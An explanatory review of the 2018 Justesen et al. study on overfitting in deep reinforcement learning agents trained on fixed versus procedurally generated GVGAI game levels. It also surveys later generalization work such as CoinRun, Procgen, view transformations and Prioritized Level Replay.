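# Justesen et al. (2018) on procedural level generation and overfitting in deep reinforcement learning

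## How game-playing agents were trained and tested before mid-2018

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) examined how well neural networks that learn to play a video game handle levels they have not seen before. A game's levels share the same rules but differ in their maps and objects. The six researchers, from the IT University of Copenhagen and New York University, compared training on a few fixed levels with training on new levels that an algorithm generated for each play, which game developers call procedural content generation (PCG). Their main concern was overfitting, which here means doing well on the training levels but clearly worse on unseen levels of the same game.

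In early 2018, most research on game-playing agents lacked the check for overfitting that had long been routine in most other areas of machine learning.

### Reinforcement learning and A2C

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a number that reflects how well it did. In one game from the 2018 study, modelled on the dungeons of Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda*, the player has to grab a key and leave through a door while enemies roam a maze, and can kill enemies with a sword for extra points. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the pixels of the current screen, and chooses an action, such as moving left or swinging the sword. The game then advances one step and returns a reward, here the change in score. An episode is one play of a level, from the start to a win, a loss or the time limit. The policy is the rule that maps observations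 to actions. In *deep* reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with several layers, and training adjusts the network's weights.

Some actions pay off only later. Walking towards the key may earn nothing for many steps. For this reason the algorithms work with the return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. Justesen (2019), in *Algorithms for Adaptive Game-playing Agents*, his doctoral dissertation, defines it in the standard way:

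G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

The 2018 team trained its agents with Advantage Actor-Critic, or A2C. The network in A2C has two outputs. The "actor" gives a probability for each available action. The "critic" gives a single number, V(s), which is a prediction of the return from the current screen s. Training repeats a short cycle:

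1. The agent plays a few steps and draws each action at random, following the actor's probabilities.
2. The algorithm adds up the discounted rewards from those steps. To cover the rest of the episode, it adds the critic's (discounted) prediction for the screen on which the steps ended.
3. It subtracts what the critic had predicted at the start. The difference, G_t − V(s), is an estimate of the advantage of the action.
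4. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm changes the weights so that the action becomes more probable on that screen. If it is negative, the action becomes less probable.
5. The algorithm also moves the critic's prediction closer to the return, by reducing the squared error (G_t − V(s))².

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 2.0, the agent turns right, and the return comes out at 3.0. The advantage is +1.0, and turning right becomes more likely. Had the return been 1.5, the advantage would have been −0.5 and the same move would have become less likely, even though it still earned points. In symbols, with θ for the actor's weights and α for a small step size, the update is

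θ ← θ + α (G_t − V(s)) ∇ ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a on screen s. The subtraction matters because in a favourable position every action may lead to a high return. As Justesen explains, an update on the raw return would then raise the probability of all of them and do little to separate good moves from mediocre ones.

A2C runs several copies of the game in parallel, while one central process holds the network, selects the actions and makes the updates. The 2018 experiment used 12 copies and updated the network every five steps.

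All the rewards and scores in this training cycle come from the levels on which the agent trains. If there is only one map, a network can learn moves that depend on how that map looks and earn as much reward as a network that could find a key on any map. The update rule then has no basis for favoring the more general network, and the two can't be told apart by their training scores.

### Training scores and test scores

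Supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples such as photographs tagged with the object's name, has the same weakness. A large network can memorize the labels of its training photographs and still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore keep part of the data out of training and report accuracy on that part.

Justesen and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning researchers commonly reported results on the same task the agent had trained on. The most popular benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Researchers typically trained an agent on one of these games and published its score in that same game. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) described this in *Gotta Learn Fast* as a tendency to "train on the test set".

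Atari researchers had noticed a narrower version of the problem. The original benchmark was deterministic, so the agent always started in the same state and the same sequence of actions always had the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warned that such a benchmark does not effectively distinguish robust policies from brittle memorization. An algorithm called Brute, which searched for good action sequences without looking at the screen, at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. The usual remedy was to add randomness. With "sticky actions", for instance, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. This catches an agent that replays a fixed script, but it does not test whether an agent can play a layout it has never seen, because the layout stays the same.

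The direct measure is the generalization gap:

generalization gap = average score on training levels − average score on unseen test levels

Suppose a hypothetical agent scores 7 and 8 on its two training levels, and 2, 1 and 0 on three new ones. Its averages are 7.5 and 1, so the gap between them is 6.5 points. An agent that scores 1 on every level has a gap of zero but plays badly, so the gap has to be read alongside the test score. A gap can also appear without any overfitting if the test levels are harder than the training levels. Drawing both sets at random from one large pool mostly prevents this.

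### Warnings before the 2018 study

Julian Togelius, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had encountered the problem twelve years earlier. In *Evolving robust and specialized car racing skills*, Togelius and Lucas (2006) taught neural networks to drive simulated radio-controlled cars. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best networks in a population and replaces the rest with randomly altered copies. Each network received the car's speed, the direction to the next waypoint and six readings of the distance to the walls. Its score was roughly the number of laps it completed in a fixed time.

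Togelius's doctoral thesis, *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation* (2007), gives the full results for eight tracks. A network that had evolved on track 5 scored 2.37 there and no more than 0.2 on any of the other seven. Networks generally did poorly on tracks they had not evolved on, though one from track 1 drove track 3 better than its own. Evolving networks on six tracks at once from the start did not help, since none reached an average score above 1. It did work, in some runs, to start with one track and add another whenever the best network averaged 1.5 on the tracks so far. One network from such a run averaged between 1.48 and 2.56 on each of the six.

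The same network scored only 0.40 and 0.16 on the two tracks left out of this process. These were also the two hardest tracks, which no run had mastered from scratch, so the low scores could reflect difficulty as much as a failure to generalize. There is some evidence that the network had still learned a general skill. When Togelius and Lucas evolved an improved version of such a network further on track 7, all ten runs mastered the track.

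In April 2018, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues published a far more controlled test in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built a maze game in which a random seed determined each level, so they could make as many levels as they liked and keep a separate pool for testing. The agent had to collect two objects worth +1 each, avoid two worth −1, and then take a final object worth 0.1 that ended the episode. It lost a point if it did not finish within 200 steps. The best possible score on every level was 2.1. The simplest version was an empty 9-by-9 room, and two harder versions on a larger grid added obstacles or tunnels. The team trained the agent with A3C, a close relative of A2C in which the parallel copies update the network at different times.

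Agents were trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. There was also a memorization test, in which each object in a training level had a 50% chance of having the sign of its reward flipped. The flips stayed the same each time a level came back, so an agent could learn them only level by level. The table gives average scores in the empty room for the three agents with the best training scores in each setting.

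| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Gap | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training scores are the same in every row, so they don't show which agents failed on new mazes and which played them perfectly. With random rewards, the levels had no general pattern of good and bad objects to learn, but the networks could memorize enough to get nearly optimal scores on 1,000 training levels. The type of network also affected test scores. The agents in the table used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole map. Fully connected networks, which don't, also reached about 2.1 in training on 1,000 normal levels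 but only 1.6 on the test levels.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the Atari remedies would expose the overfitted agents, and found that they mostly did not. Agents that did poorly on the test levels kept high scores when they replayed the training levels with sticky actions or random starting positions. The networks had memorized their levels in a way that tolerated small disturbances. Random starts sometimes revealed the overfitting. In one maze illustrated in the paper, an agent trained on ten levels collected the full reward from the usual start and none from another. They recommended keeping training and test levels separate even in games that already contain randomness. Their test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the good scores in the lower rows apply to new mazes of the same kind.

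The third warning, also from April 2018, came from Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI, who assembled 58 levels from three commercial *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and held out 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reused objects and textures from the training levels in new layouts. An agent could score up to 10,000 points per level, nearly all for progress towards the end. It could practise on each test level for a million time steps, or about 18 hours of game time, and its score was the average over all that practice. The benchmark therefore measured how much training on other levels speeds up learning on a new one, which is a more lenient test than playing the new level without practice.

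Training first on the other 47 levels raised the test-level score of an agent using PPO, another actor-critic method, from 1,489 to 3,128. That was only modestly better than the 2,749 that Rainbow, a different algorithm, reached with no earlier training. Four human players averaged 7,438 with two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level. Overfitting set in after roughly 50 million steps of joint training, when further gains on the training levels stopped improving the test results. The Sonic benchmark became the most direct inspiration for CoinRun, which OpenAI researchers presented that December in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

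### The General Video Game AI framework

Mazes like those of Zhang and colleagues are easy to generate but all pose much the same task, while Sonic has varied levels but a fixed number of them. Justesen and colleagues used the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI), which offered many different games and made new levels easy to create. GVGAI began as the software for a competition first held in 2014. According to Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) in *General Video Game AI*, the organizers wanted to stop researchers from tuning their programs to one particular game, so they judged entries on games the entrants had not seen. By mid-2018 the framework held over 160 simple two-dimensional arcade games, with five human-designed levels for each game in the competition sets.

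The games are text files in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A game file lists the types of object and how they behave, what happens when two objects collide (including any change in score), and what ends the game. It also assigns a character to each type of object. A level is a separate text file, a grid of those characters. A small invented level for the Zelda game could look like this, with w for a wall, A for the player, + for the key, g for the door and 1 for an enemy:

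```
wwwwwwwwww
wA..w...gw
w...w.1..w
w.w...ww.w
w.w.+....w
wwwwwwwwww
```

Moving the key to another corner only requires moving one character in the level's grid. The game file doesn't change, so the key still opens the door and colliding with an enemy has the same effect. If an agent's score then drops, the new layout is the cause, since nothing else has changed. A program that can write such a grid can supply a new level for every episode.

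The original GVGAI framework gave competitors a forward model, a simulator in which a program could try out actions before choosing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Torrado et al., 2018) connected GVGAI to OpenAI Gym, a standard interface between games and learning algorithms. Through Gym, the agent receives the pixels of each frame, the reward, and whether it has won or lost. It has no simulator and no access to the rules, so it must learn both the game and the layout from the screen.

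GVGAI's competition for learning agents separated training levels from test levels. In the 2018 edition, entrants could train on two levels of each of three games, and the organizers ranked them on each game's other three levels. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that in the first game, the sample deep Q-network (DQN) agent scored 61.5 on a test level that closely resembled a training level. On the other two test levels it scored −1 and 0.3, about the same as an agent that pressed buttons at random. The sample A2C agent scored 8.1, −1 and −2. Even the five levels that come with each GVGAI game are far fewer than the thousand or so mazes that nearly closed the gap between training and test performance in Zhang and colleagues' simplest game. Anyone who wanted that many levels for a GVGAI game had to write a generator.

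## The 2018 experiment with fixed and generated levels

Justesen and colleagues wrote level generators for four GVGAI games, trained agents in several ways, and tested them all on the same levels, some made by the generators and some by people. The paper had more than one version in 2018, and the results below come from the version dated late November. Justesen and colleagues presented the work on 7 December at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but did not publish it in a journal or in proceedings.

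### The games and their generators

The first game is Zelda, which has a key, a door and roaming enemies. According to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020), the player gets one point for the key, one for reaching the door with it and two for each enemy killed, and loses one for dying. A level with three enemies therefore offers at most 8 points, six of them for killing enemies.

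In Frogs, a version of *Frogger*, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen. The only reward is one point for winning, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, so the average score is also the win rate. In Solarfox, the player never stops moving and must collect every gem without touching the border or a bullet. In Boulderdash, the player must collect at least ten gems and then leave through a door, while boulders fall and enemies attack.

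The generators are "constructive", meaning that they build a playable level directly from hand-written rules, with no need to test it afterwards. The researchers wrote the rules after studying the human-designed levels of each game. The Zelda generator works as follows:

1. It builds a maze with Prim's algorithm, which starts from one cell and keeps joining neighbouring cells to the maze until every cell is connected.
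2. It removes some of the walls at random, which opens up extra routes.
3. It puts the player on a random empty tile.
4. It puts the key and the door at random places far from the player.
5. It puts enemies at random places, also far from the player.

The first step connects every cell and the second only removes walls, so the player can always reach the key and the door.

The Boulderdash generator makes cave-like maps with cellular automata, a method that repeatedly sets each tile according to its neighbours. It then places the player, door, gems and enemies at random. The Frogs generator turns each row between the player and the goal into road, water or forest, and adds cars and floating logs. The Solarfox generator places gems in one part of the map and copies the pattern to the rest.

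Each generator also takes a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Higher settings add enemies or things to collect and make the layout more complex. In Frogs and Boulderdash they also enlarge the area where the player can move. The researchers estimated that each generator could make around 10⁸ different levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty, so an agent would almost never see the same hard level twice.

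### Training regimes and test levels

GVGAI numbers its five human-designed levels from 0 to 4. The team compared four kinds of training:

- on a single human-designed level, either level 0 or level 4;
- on levels 0 to 3, with one drawn at random for each episode;
- on generated levels of constant difficulty, which the paper calls PCG 0.5 or PCG 1 after the setting;
- on generated levels whose difficulty follows the agent's results, which the paper calls Progressive PCG, or PPCG.

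The team trained four networks under each regime, and each network played 30 episodes on every test set, so an average score normally covers 120 episodes. The test sets were 30 generated levels of difficulty 0.5, another 30 of difficulty 1, and each of the five human-designed levels. The paper gives no measure of spread for the test scores, and most averages come from only four networks, so a difference of a few tenths of a point is hard to interpret.

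The researchers ran the full comparison only on Zelda. For the other three games, they had enough computing power to train with PCG 1 and PPCG but not on fixed levels.

### How PPCG sets the difficulty

Under PPCG the difficulty starts at 0, rises by 0.01 after a win and falls by 0.01 after a loss. Episodes from all 12 parallel copies of the game change the same difficulty value. To get from 0 to 1, the agent needs at least 100 more wins than losses.

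If the agent wins a fraction p of its episodes, the average change in difficulty per episode is

0.01p − 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01(2p − 1).

At a steady win rate of 60%, the difficulty rises by an average of 0.002 per episode and goes from minimum to maximum in about 500 episodes. At a 50% win rate it stops rising, regardless of the agent's score. If the difficulty rises above the level where the agent wins half its episodes, the agent loses more often and the difficulty falls again.

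This would explain why the difficulty in Boulderdash never got past about 0.2. The agents scored well in training but no longer won often enough to reach harder levels. After watching replays, the researchers suggested that boulders and enemies killed the agents early once the generator began to introduce these hazards. The difficulty rule also counts only wins, while A2C maximizes the score. An agent in Boulderdash can earn points from a few nearby gems, but to win it must collect ten gems and reach the door. It can therefore keep improving its score on easy levels without reaching harder ones.

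### What agents learned from fixed levels

The table gives average scores in Zelda. An asterisk marks a level on which the agent had trained.

| Training | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Generated, difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |
| Random actions | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Level 0, 60M steps | 6.97* | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
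| Level 4, 60M steps | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93* | 0.07 |
| Levels 0 to 3, 60M steps | 6.95* | 7.17* | 7.20* | 8.17* | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| PCG 0.5, 60M steps | 2.21 | 2.28 | 0.92 | 2.27 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| PCG 1, 60M steps | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| PPCG, 60M steps | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| PCG 1, 100M steps | 2.49 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 2.04 | −0.29 | 4.38 |
| PPCG, 100M steps | 2.71 | 3.74 | 2.84 | 1.90 | 0.88 | 4.51 |

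Agents that trained only on level 0 averaged 6.97 out of 8 there. On the other four human-designed levels they averaged between −0.58 and 0.07, and they did worse than random play on three of them. The generalization gap across those four levels was 7.3 points. Death costs one point, so averages around −0.5 suggest the agents often died before scoring anything. Balla and colleagues, who also recorded wins, got a similar result two years later. Their standard A2C agents won 65% of episodes on the one Zelda level they had trained on and none on the other four.

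Agents trained on levels 0 to 3 together scored high on all four, but averaged 1.91 on level 4, about 5.5 points below their training scores. Justesen and colleagues describe the test scores as only marginally higher than those from single-level training, but agents trained only on level 0 had scored −0.58 on level 4, 2.5 points lower. The 1.91 is also higher than the level 4 score of any agent trained on generated levels. After the same 60 million steps, PPCG agents scored 0.96 and PCG 1 agents −0.62.

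Training on four human-designed levels therefore prepared agents for level 4 better than training on a practically endless supply of generated ones. This result is weak evidence because the team held out only one human-designed level from the four-level training, and level 4 may happen to resemble one of the others. Repeating the training with each of the five levels left out in turn would have been a better test. On new generated levels, the agents trained on levels 0 to 3 scored lower, at 2.37, than PCG 1 at 3.56 and PPCG at 4.28.

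The study provides no evidence on fixed-level training outside Zelda, and later experiments by Balla and colleagues suggest that the harm from such training varies a lot from game to game. Balla and colleagues trained agents on two levels at a time. In Missile Command, a game with no randomness, A2C agents won every episode on their first two levels but only 0% and 2% on two others. The fifth level is impossible to lose. In Seaquest, where a player wins by surviving, A2C agents trained on levels 0 and 3 won every episode on all five levels. That result excludes one of the three training runs, in which the agent failed to learn.

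### Constant and rising difficulty

The 2018 paper first appeared in June as *Procedural Level Generation Improves Generality of Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By November the researchers had replaced "Improves Generality" with the more neutral "Illuminating Generalization", and they said their main goal was to better understand overfitting, not to achieve strong results on human-designed levels.

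In Zelda, PPCG had only a small lead over PCG 1 on generated levels of difficulty 1. PPCG scored 4.28 and PCG 1 scored 3.56 after 60 million steps, and they scored 4.51 and 4.38 after 100 million. PPCG agents did nearly as well after 60 million steps as PCG 1 agents did after 100 million, so the easier start may have saved training time. PPCG also led on four of the five human-designed levels. Averaged over all five, it scored 2.41 after 100 million steps and PCG 1 scored 1.39. The paper's conclusion that PPCG was superior across both generated and human-designed Zelda levels is too strong, because PCG 1 did better on human-designed level 3 after both 60 and 100 million steps. PCG 0.5, which kept the difficulty in the middle throughout, scored 4.00 on levels of difficulty 1 after 60 million steps, 0.28 less than PPCG.

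The results on Frogs are much better evidence that raising the difficulty during training helps. After 40 million steps, PPCG agents won 57% of episodes on new levels of difficulty 1, while PCG 1 agents won none. A plausible reason is that Frogs gives no reward until the player reaches the goal, so an agent that never gets there by chance has no successful episode to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* reports the same failure on a single fixed level, where neither A2C nor two versions of DQN found a way to win in a million frames. The easy levels in the 2018 generator were smaller and had a shorter route to the goal, so an agent early in training could occasionally win by luck. PPCG then lengthened the route as the agent's win rate improved.

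In the other two games, PPCG did worse than PCG 1 because its difficulty never reached the top of the range. On Boulderdash levels of difficulty 1, PPCG agents scored 4.86 after 60 million steps and PCG 1 agents scored 8.32. Random play scored 3.71, not far below PPCG. In Solarfox, PPCG agents scored 21.40 after 40 million steps and PCG 1 agents scored 32.43. The PPCG agents in Solarfox mostly moved back and forth around the starting point to pick up nearby gems. The researchers thought they did this because the easy levels had gems close to the start.

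Results from the four games suggest that gradually rising difficulty is most useful when an untrained agent gets no reward on hard levels. Boulderdash and Solarfox award points during a level, so an agent can learn something from hard levels immediately. In those games, withholding hard levels until the agent wins more than half the time can hinder its learning.

### Overfitting to a generator

Training on generated levels can lead to what Justesen and colleagues call overfitting "on a higher level". An agent may learn to play any level from one generator, including levels it has never seen, and still fail on levels from another source. Levels from the same generator share patterns, such as the position of the goal or the amount of open space, and a policy can come to depend on these patterns just as it can depend on a single map. Testing on human-designed levels can expose the problem, but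 testing on new levels from the same generator cannot, because they share the same patterns.

The next table compares average scores on generated levels of difficulty 1 with the average over the five human-designed levels. The Zelda scores were taken after 100 million steps.

| Game | Test levels | Maximum | Random | PCG 1 | PPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | Generated | 6.87 | 0.22 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
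| Zelda | Human-designed | 8.40 | 0.09 | 1.39 | 2.41 |
| Solarfox | Generated | 51.83 | −4.55 | 32.43 | 21.40 |
| Solarfox | Human-designed | 46.00 | −2.51 | 28.39 | 17.30 |
| Frogs | Generated | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Frogs | Human-designed | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Boulderdash | Generated | 29.80 | 3.71 | 8.32 | 4.86 |
| Boulderdash | Human-designed | 50.00 | 2.05 | 6.97 | 1.77 |

Transfer from generated to human-designed levels was by far the best in Solarfox. PCG 1 reached 63% of the maximum on generated levels and 62% on human-designed ones. However, both figures come from the only PCG 1 training run the team had completed in Solarfox. The three PPCG runs also scored similarly on both kinds of level, with 41% on generated levels and 38% on human-designed ones.

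In Frogs, PPCG agents that won 57% of the hard generated levels did not win a single episode on any human-designed level. The researchers judged the human-designed levels to be comparable in difficulty to generated levels of difficulty 1, so difficulty may not fully explain the failure. A computer can win the game, as planning programs with access to a simulator have done. However, the experiment did not include an agent trained on the human-designed Frogs levels, so it does not show whether A2C could learn them at all.

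Zelda falls between these two cases. PPCG agents got 66% of the available points on generated levels and 29% on human-designed ones, still well above random play. One possible cause of the drop is that generated levels have fewer enemies. Under the scoring rules, the maximum of 8 or 10 points on human-designed levels means three or four enemies, while the average maximum of 6.87 on generated levels implies about 2.4, so agents trained on generated levels had less practice against larger groups. In Boulderdash, PCG 1 agents beat random play on every human-designed level but collected only 14% of the available points. PPCG agents, trained only on easy levels, did slightly worse than random play on average.

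To see how far the generated levels differed from the human-designed ones, the team generated 1,000 levels of difficulty 1 for each game. They encoded both kinds of level as long lists of ones and zeros that record which type of object is on which tile. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduced each list to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation between levels as possible, so each level could be plotted as a point. The DBSCAN algorithm then grouped points that lay close together and marked isolated points as outliers.

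The results fit the agents' scores in some games but not in others. In Solarfox the generated levels formed three groups: those with only green gems, those with only blue gems and those with both. All five human-designed levels fell into the two single-colour groups, which is consistent with the good transfer. In Frogs the generated levels split into 19 groups, because changing one row from road to water alters a whole strip of tiles. Human-designed level 4 was the most distant outlier, and the agents may have failed there because it has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. But the agents also lost every episode on levels 0 to 3, which lay near one of the generated groups. The researchers wrote that the reason was not clear.

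Zelda and Boulderdash, however, show that distance on the map was a poor guide to how much performance an agent would lose. All the Zelda levels, including the human-designed ones, belonged to a single group, yet the share of points that PCG 1 agents collected fell from 64% on generated levels to 17% on human-designed ones. In Boulderdash, every human-designed level was a distant outlier, but the share fell only from 28% to 14%.

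This is not very surprising, because two numbers leave out most of a level's detail and the encoding compares levels tile by tile. Shifting an entire maze one tile to the right would greatly change the list of ones and zeros, though the game would play almost the same. Adding a single wall in a corridor could force the player onto a completely different route with little change to the list. A more direct way to find the cause would be to change one feature of the generator, such as allowing rivers on the starting row in Frogs, then train new agents and test them on the same human-designed levels.

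## Later tests with more levels, other networks and other inputs, 2018 to 2026

The largest fixed set in the 2018 experiment had only four levels, so the results could not show how many levels an agent needs before it stops overfitting. Researchers at OpenAI measured this in December 2018 with CoinRun, a game they built for the purpose.

### How many levels are enough

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the far left of a level and a single coin at the far right is the only source of reward. Touching any of the fixed or moving obstacles in between kills the agent. A random seed determines each level, including its difficulty (1, 2 or 3). OpenAI's *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cited the GVGAI study and noted that training could be more efficient if the difficulty followed the agent's skill, as in PPCG, but left this out for simplicity.

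They used PPO to train some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator without further training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions. The small network has three convolutional layers, and the larger one, IMPALA, is deeper.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test |
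|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With the small network, the generalization gap falls from 32.7 points at 100 training levels to 1.7 at 16,000. About a third of that drop comes from lower training scores. The IMPALA network's training score stays near 98%, and its gap is less than two points with 4,000 levels. But with 100 levels, it does no better on new levels than the small network.

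On this evidence, the 2018 agents failed on new levels partly because they trained on only one to four levels. The same kind of learning can produce general policies from a fixed set of levels if the set is large enough, and the size needed depends on the game. The OpenAI team also built RandomMazes, in which agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92% of those levels and 68% of new ones. The gap was still almost 12 percentage points with 16,000 training levels and fell to about one point with 64,000. In the simplest maze game of Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 training levels had been nearly enough.

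All of CoinRun's test levels come from the training generator, so the benchmark cannot detect overfitting to a generator.

The team then trained agents on 500 levels using several remedies from supervised learning. They penalized large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), covered random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles, and used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. All of these improved test scores, and making the agent act more randomly during training helped even more. The CoinRun result suggests that randomness during training can reduce overfitting, although Zhang and colleagues had found that randomness at test time mostly fails to expose it.

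In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Two of them, Miner and Leaper, draw directly on the 2018 study and resemble its Boulderdash and Frogs. In the standard test, an agent trains on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps and then plays levels from the game's full range. The team also varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough, presumably because skills from some levels helped on others.

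Another Procgen experiment more closely resembled the small fixed level sets of 2018. Agents played the same sequence of levels in every episode, advancing after each success, much as in an Atari game. They rarely got past the twentieth level. In most games they became competent on the first several levels, but their test scores on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

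Cobbe and colleagues list the GVGAI study among those in which agents overfit to "remarkably large training sets". Agents did so in CoinRun, but Justesen and colleagues did not test large fixed sets of levels.

### Changing what the agent sees

A GVGAI agent normally sees the whole map from a fixed viewpoint. It has to find its own character, a small patch of pixels, and work out what each action does at every place on the screen. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, argued that this view was partly to blame for poor generalization. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2018 study. They tried three changes to the picture:

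- Translation shifts the picture so that the player's character is always in the centre.
- Rotation turns it so that the character always faces up. A program converts the agent's chosen direction back before the game carries out the move.
- Cropping removes everything except a small area around the character. It always includes translation.

For each combination, the team trained three A2C networks per game on the five human-designed levels. They tested the Zelda networks on 45 new human-designed levels. For Boulderdash and Solarfox they used 50 levels from the 2018 generators, reversing the 2018 test of transfer from generated to human-designed levels. The team also made the Solarfox character move in whole-tile steps. The table gives the percentage of episodes won.

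| View | Zelda: training | Zelda: test | Solarfox: training | Solarfox: test | Boulderdash: training | Boulderdash: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.7 | 0.4 | 87.7 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotation | 81.0 | 1.1 | 29.5 | 1.5 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| Translation | 78.7 | 1.0 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| Translation and rotation | 75.0 | 0.9 | 74.0 | 55.1 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| Translation and cropping | 66.7 | 5.2 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
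| All three | 65.7 | 22.0 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 10.7 | 1.0 |

In Solarfox, test wins rose from 49.0% to 90.7% with only five training levels, and translation alone accounts for most of the gain. Success in this game depends on the character's distance from gems, bullets and the border, which is easier to read from a centred picture. In Zelda, it took all three changes to raise test wins from 0.4% to 22.0%, and a gap of more than 40 points remained. In Boulderdash, the agents rarely won even on their training levels, so the results are not very informative about generalization. Ye and colleagues suspected that the agents could not tell how many diamonds they had collected.

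A local view does not prevent overfitting by itself. The agents in RandomMazes saw only a 9-by-9 patch around them, which amounts to translation and cropping, and still had a gap of 24 points after training on 1,000 levels. The changes probably help by making different levels look more alike, so each training level prepares the agent for more of the situations it will meet later.

The clearest failure in the study was in Simple Zelda, a much easier game with a key and a door but no walls or enemies. The player starts in the middle, and the key and door were both to the left in all 1,190 training levels and both to the right in the 1,190 test levels. With the original view, agents won 100% of training episodes and 0.0% of test episodes.

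More training levels could not have fixed this, because the training set already contained every possible arrangement with both objects on the left. The agents had no reason to learn to go anywhere else. Rotation helped most, raising test wins to 70.5% on its own and to 62.9% with the other two changes, while no view without rotation exceeded 14.9%. The character started each episode facing a random direction, so after rotation the left side of the map could appear anywhere on the screen.

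In early trials, even agents with all three changes kept going left. Ye and colleagues concluded that the network was identifying the original map's left from the character's image, whose pixels looked different after rotation. In their experiments, they replaced the character with a plain square, and this always improved test results.

### Choosing the next level

PPCG requires a generator with a difficulty setting, but many generators take only a random seed, which does not indicate how hard the level will be. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, cited the 2018 study as evidence that matching levels to an agent's ability can improve generalization. Their method, PLR, does something similar without controlling the generator, by choosing which levels the agent replays.

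After each episode, PLR scores the level by how wrong the critic's predictions were. The error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward and V is the critic's prediction, as in A2C. PLR combines the errors from each step onwards, with less weight on later ones, and averages the size of the result over the episode:

score = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k |.

T is the length of the episode, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much later errors count. The score is low if the agent always wins a level, because the critic learns to predict the win, and also if the agent always fails and gets nothing. It tends to be high on levels that the agent sometimes wins, and Jiang and colleagues reasoned that the agent can learn most from these.

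PLR then picks the next level as follows:

1. It decides between a new level and an old one. If the agent has seen 50 of its 200 training levels, the chance of replaying an old one is 25%.
2. For a replay, it usually picks by score. It ranks the levels and gives each a probability proportional to (1/rank)^{1/β}.
3. In a fraction ρ of replays, it picks by time instead, with a probability proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. This keeps old scores from going out of date.

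On Procgen, the researchers set both β and ρ to 0.1. The exponent in the second step is then 10, which makes the top level 1,024 times as likely as the second. About 90% of replays therefore go to the level with the highest current score. That level changes as the critic learns, because the critic's errors on it shrink and another level then has the highest score.

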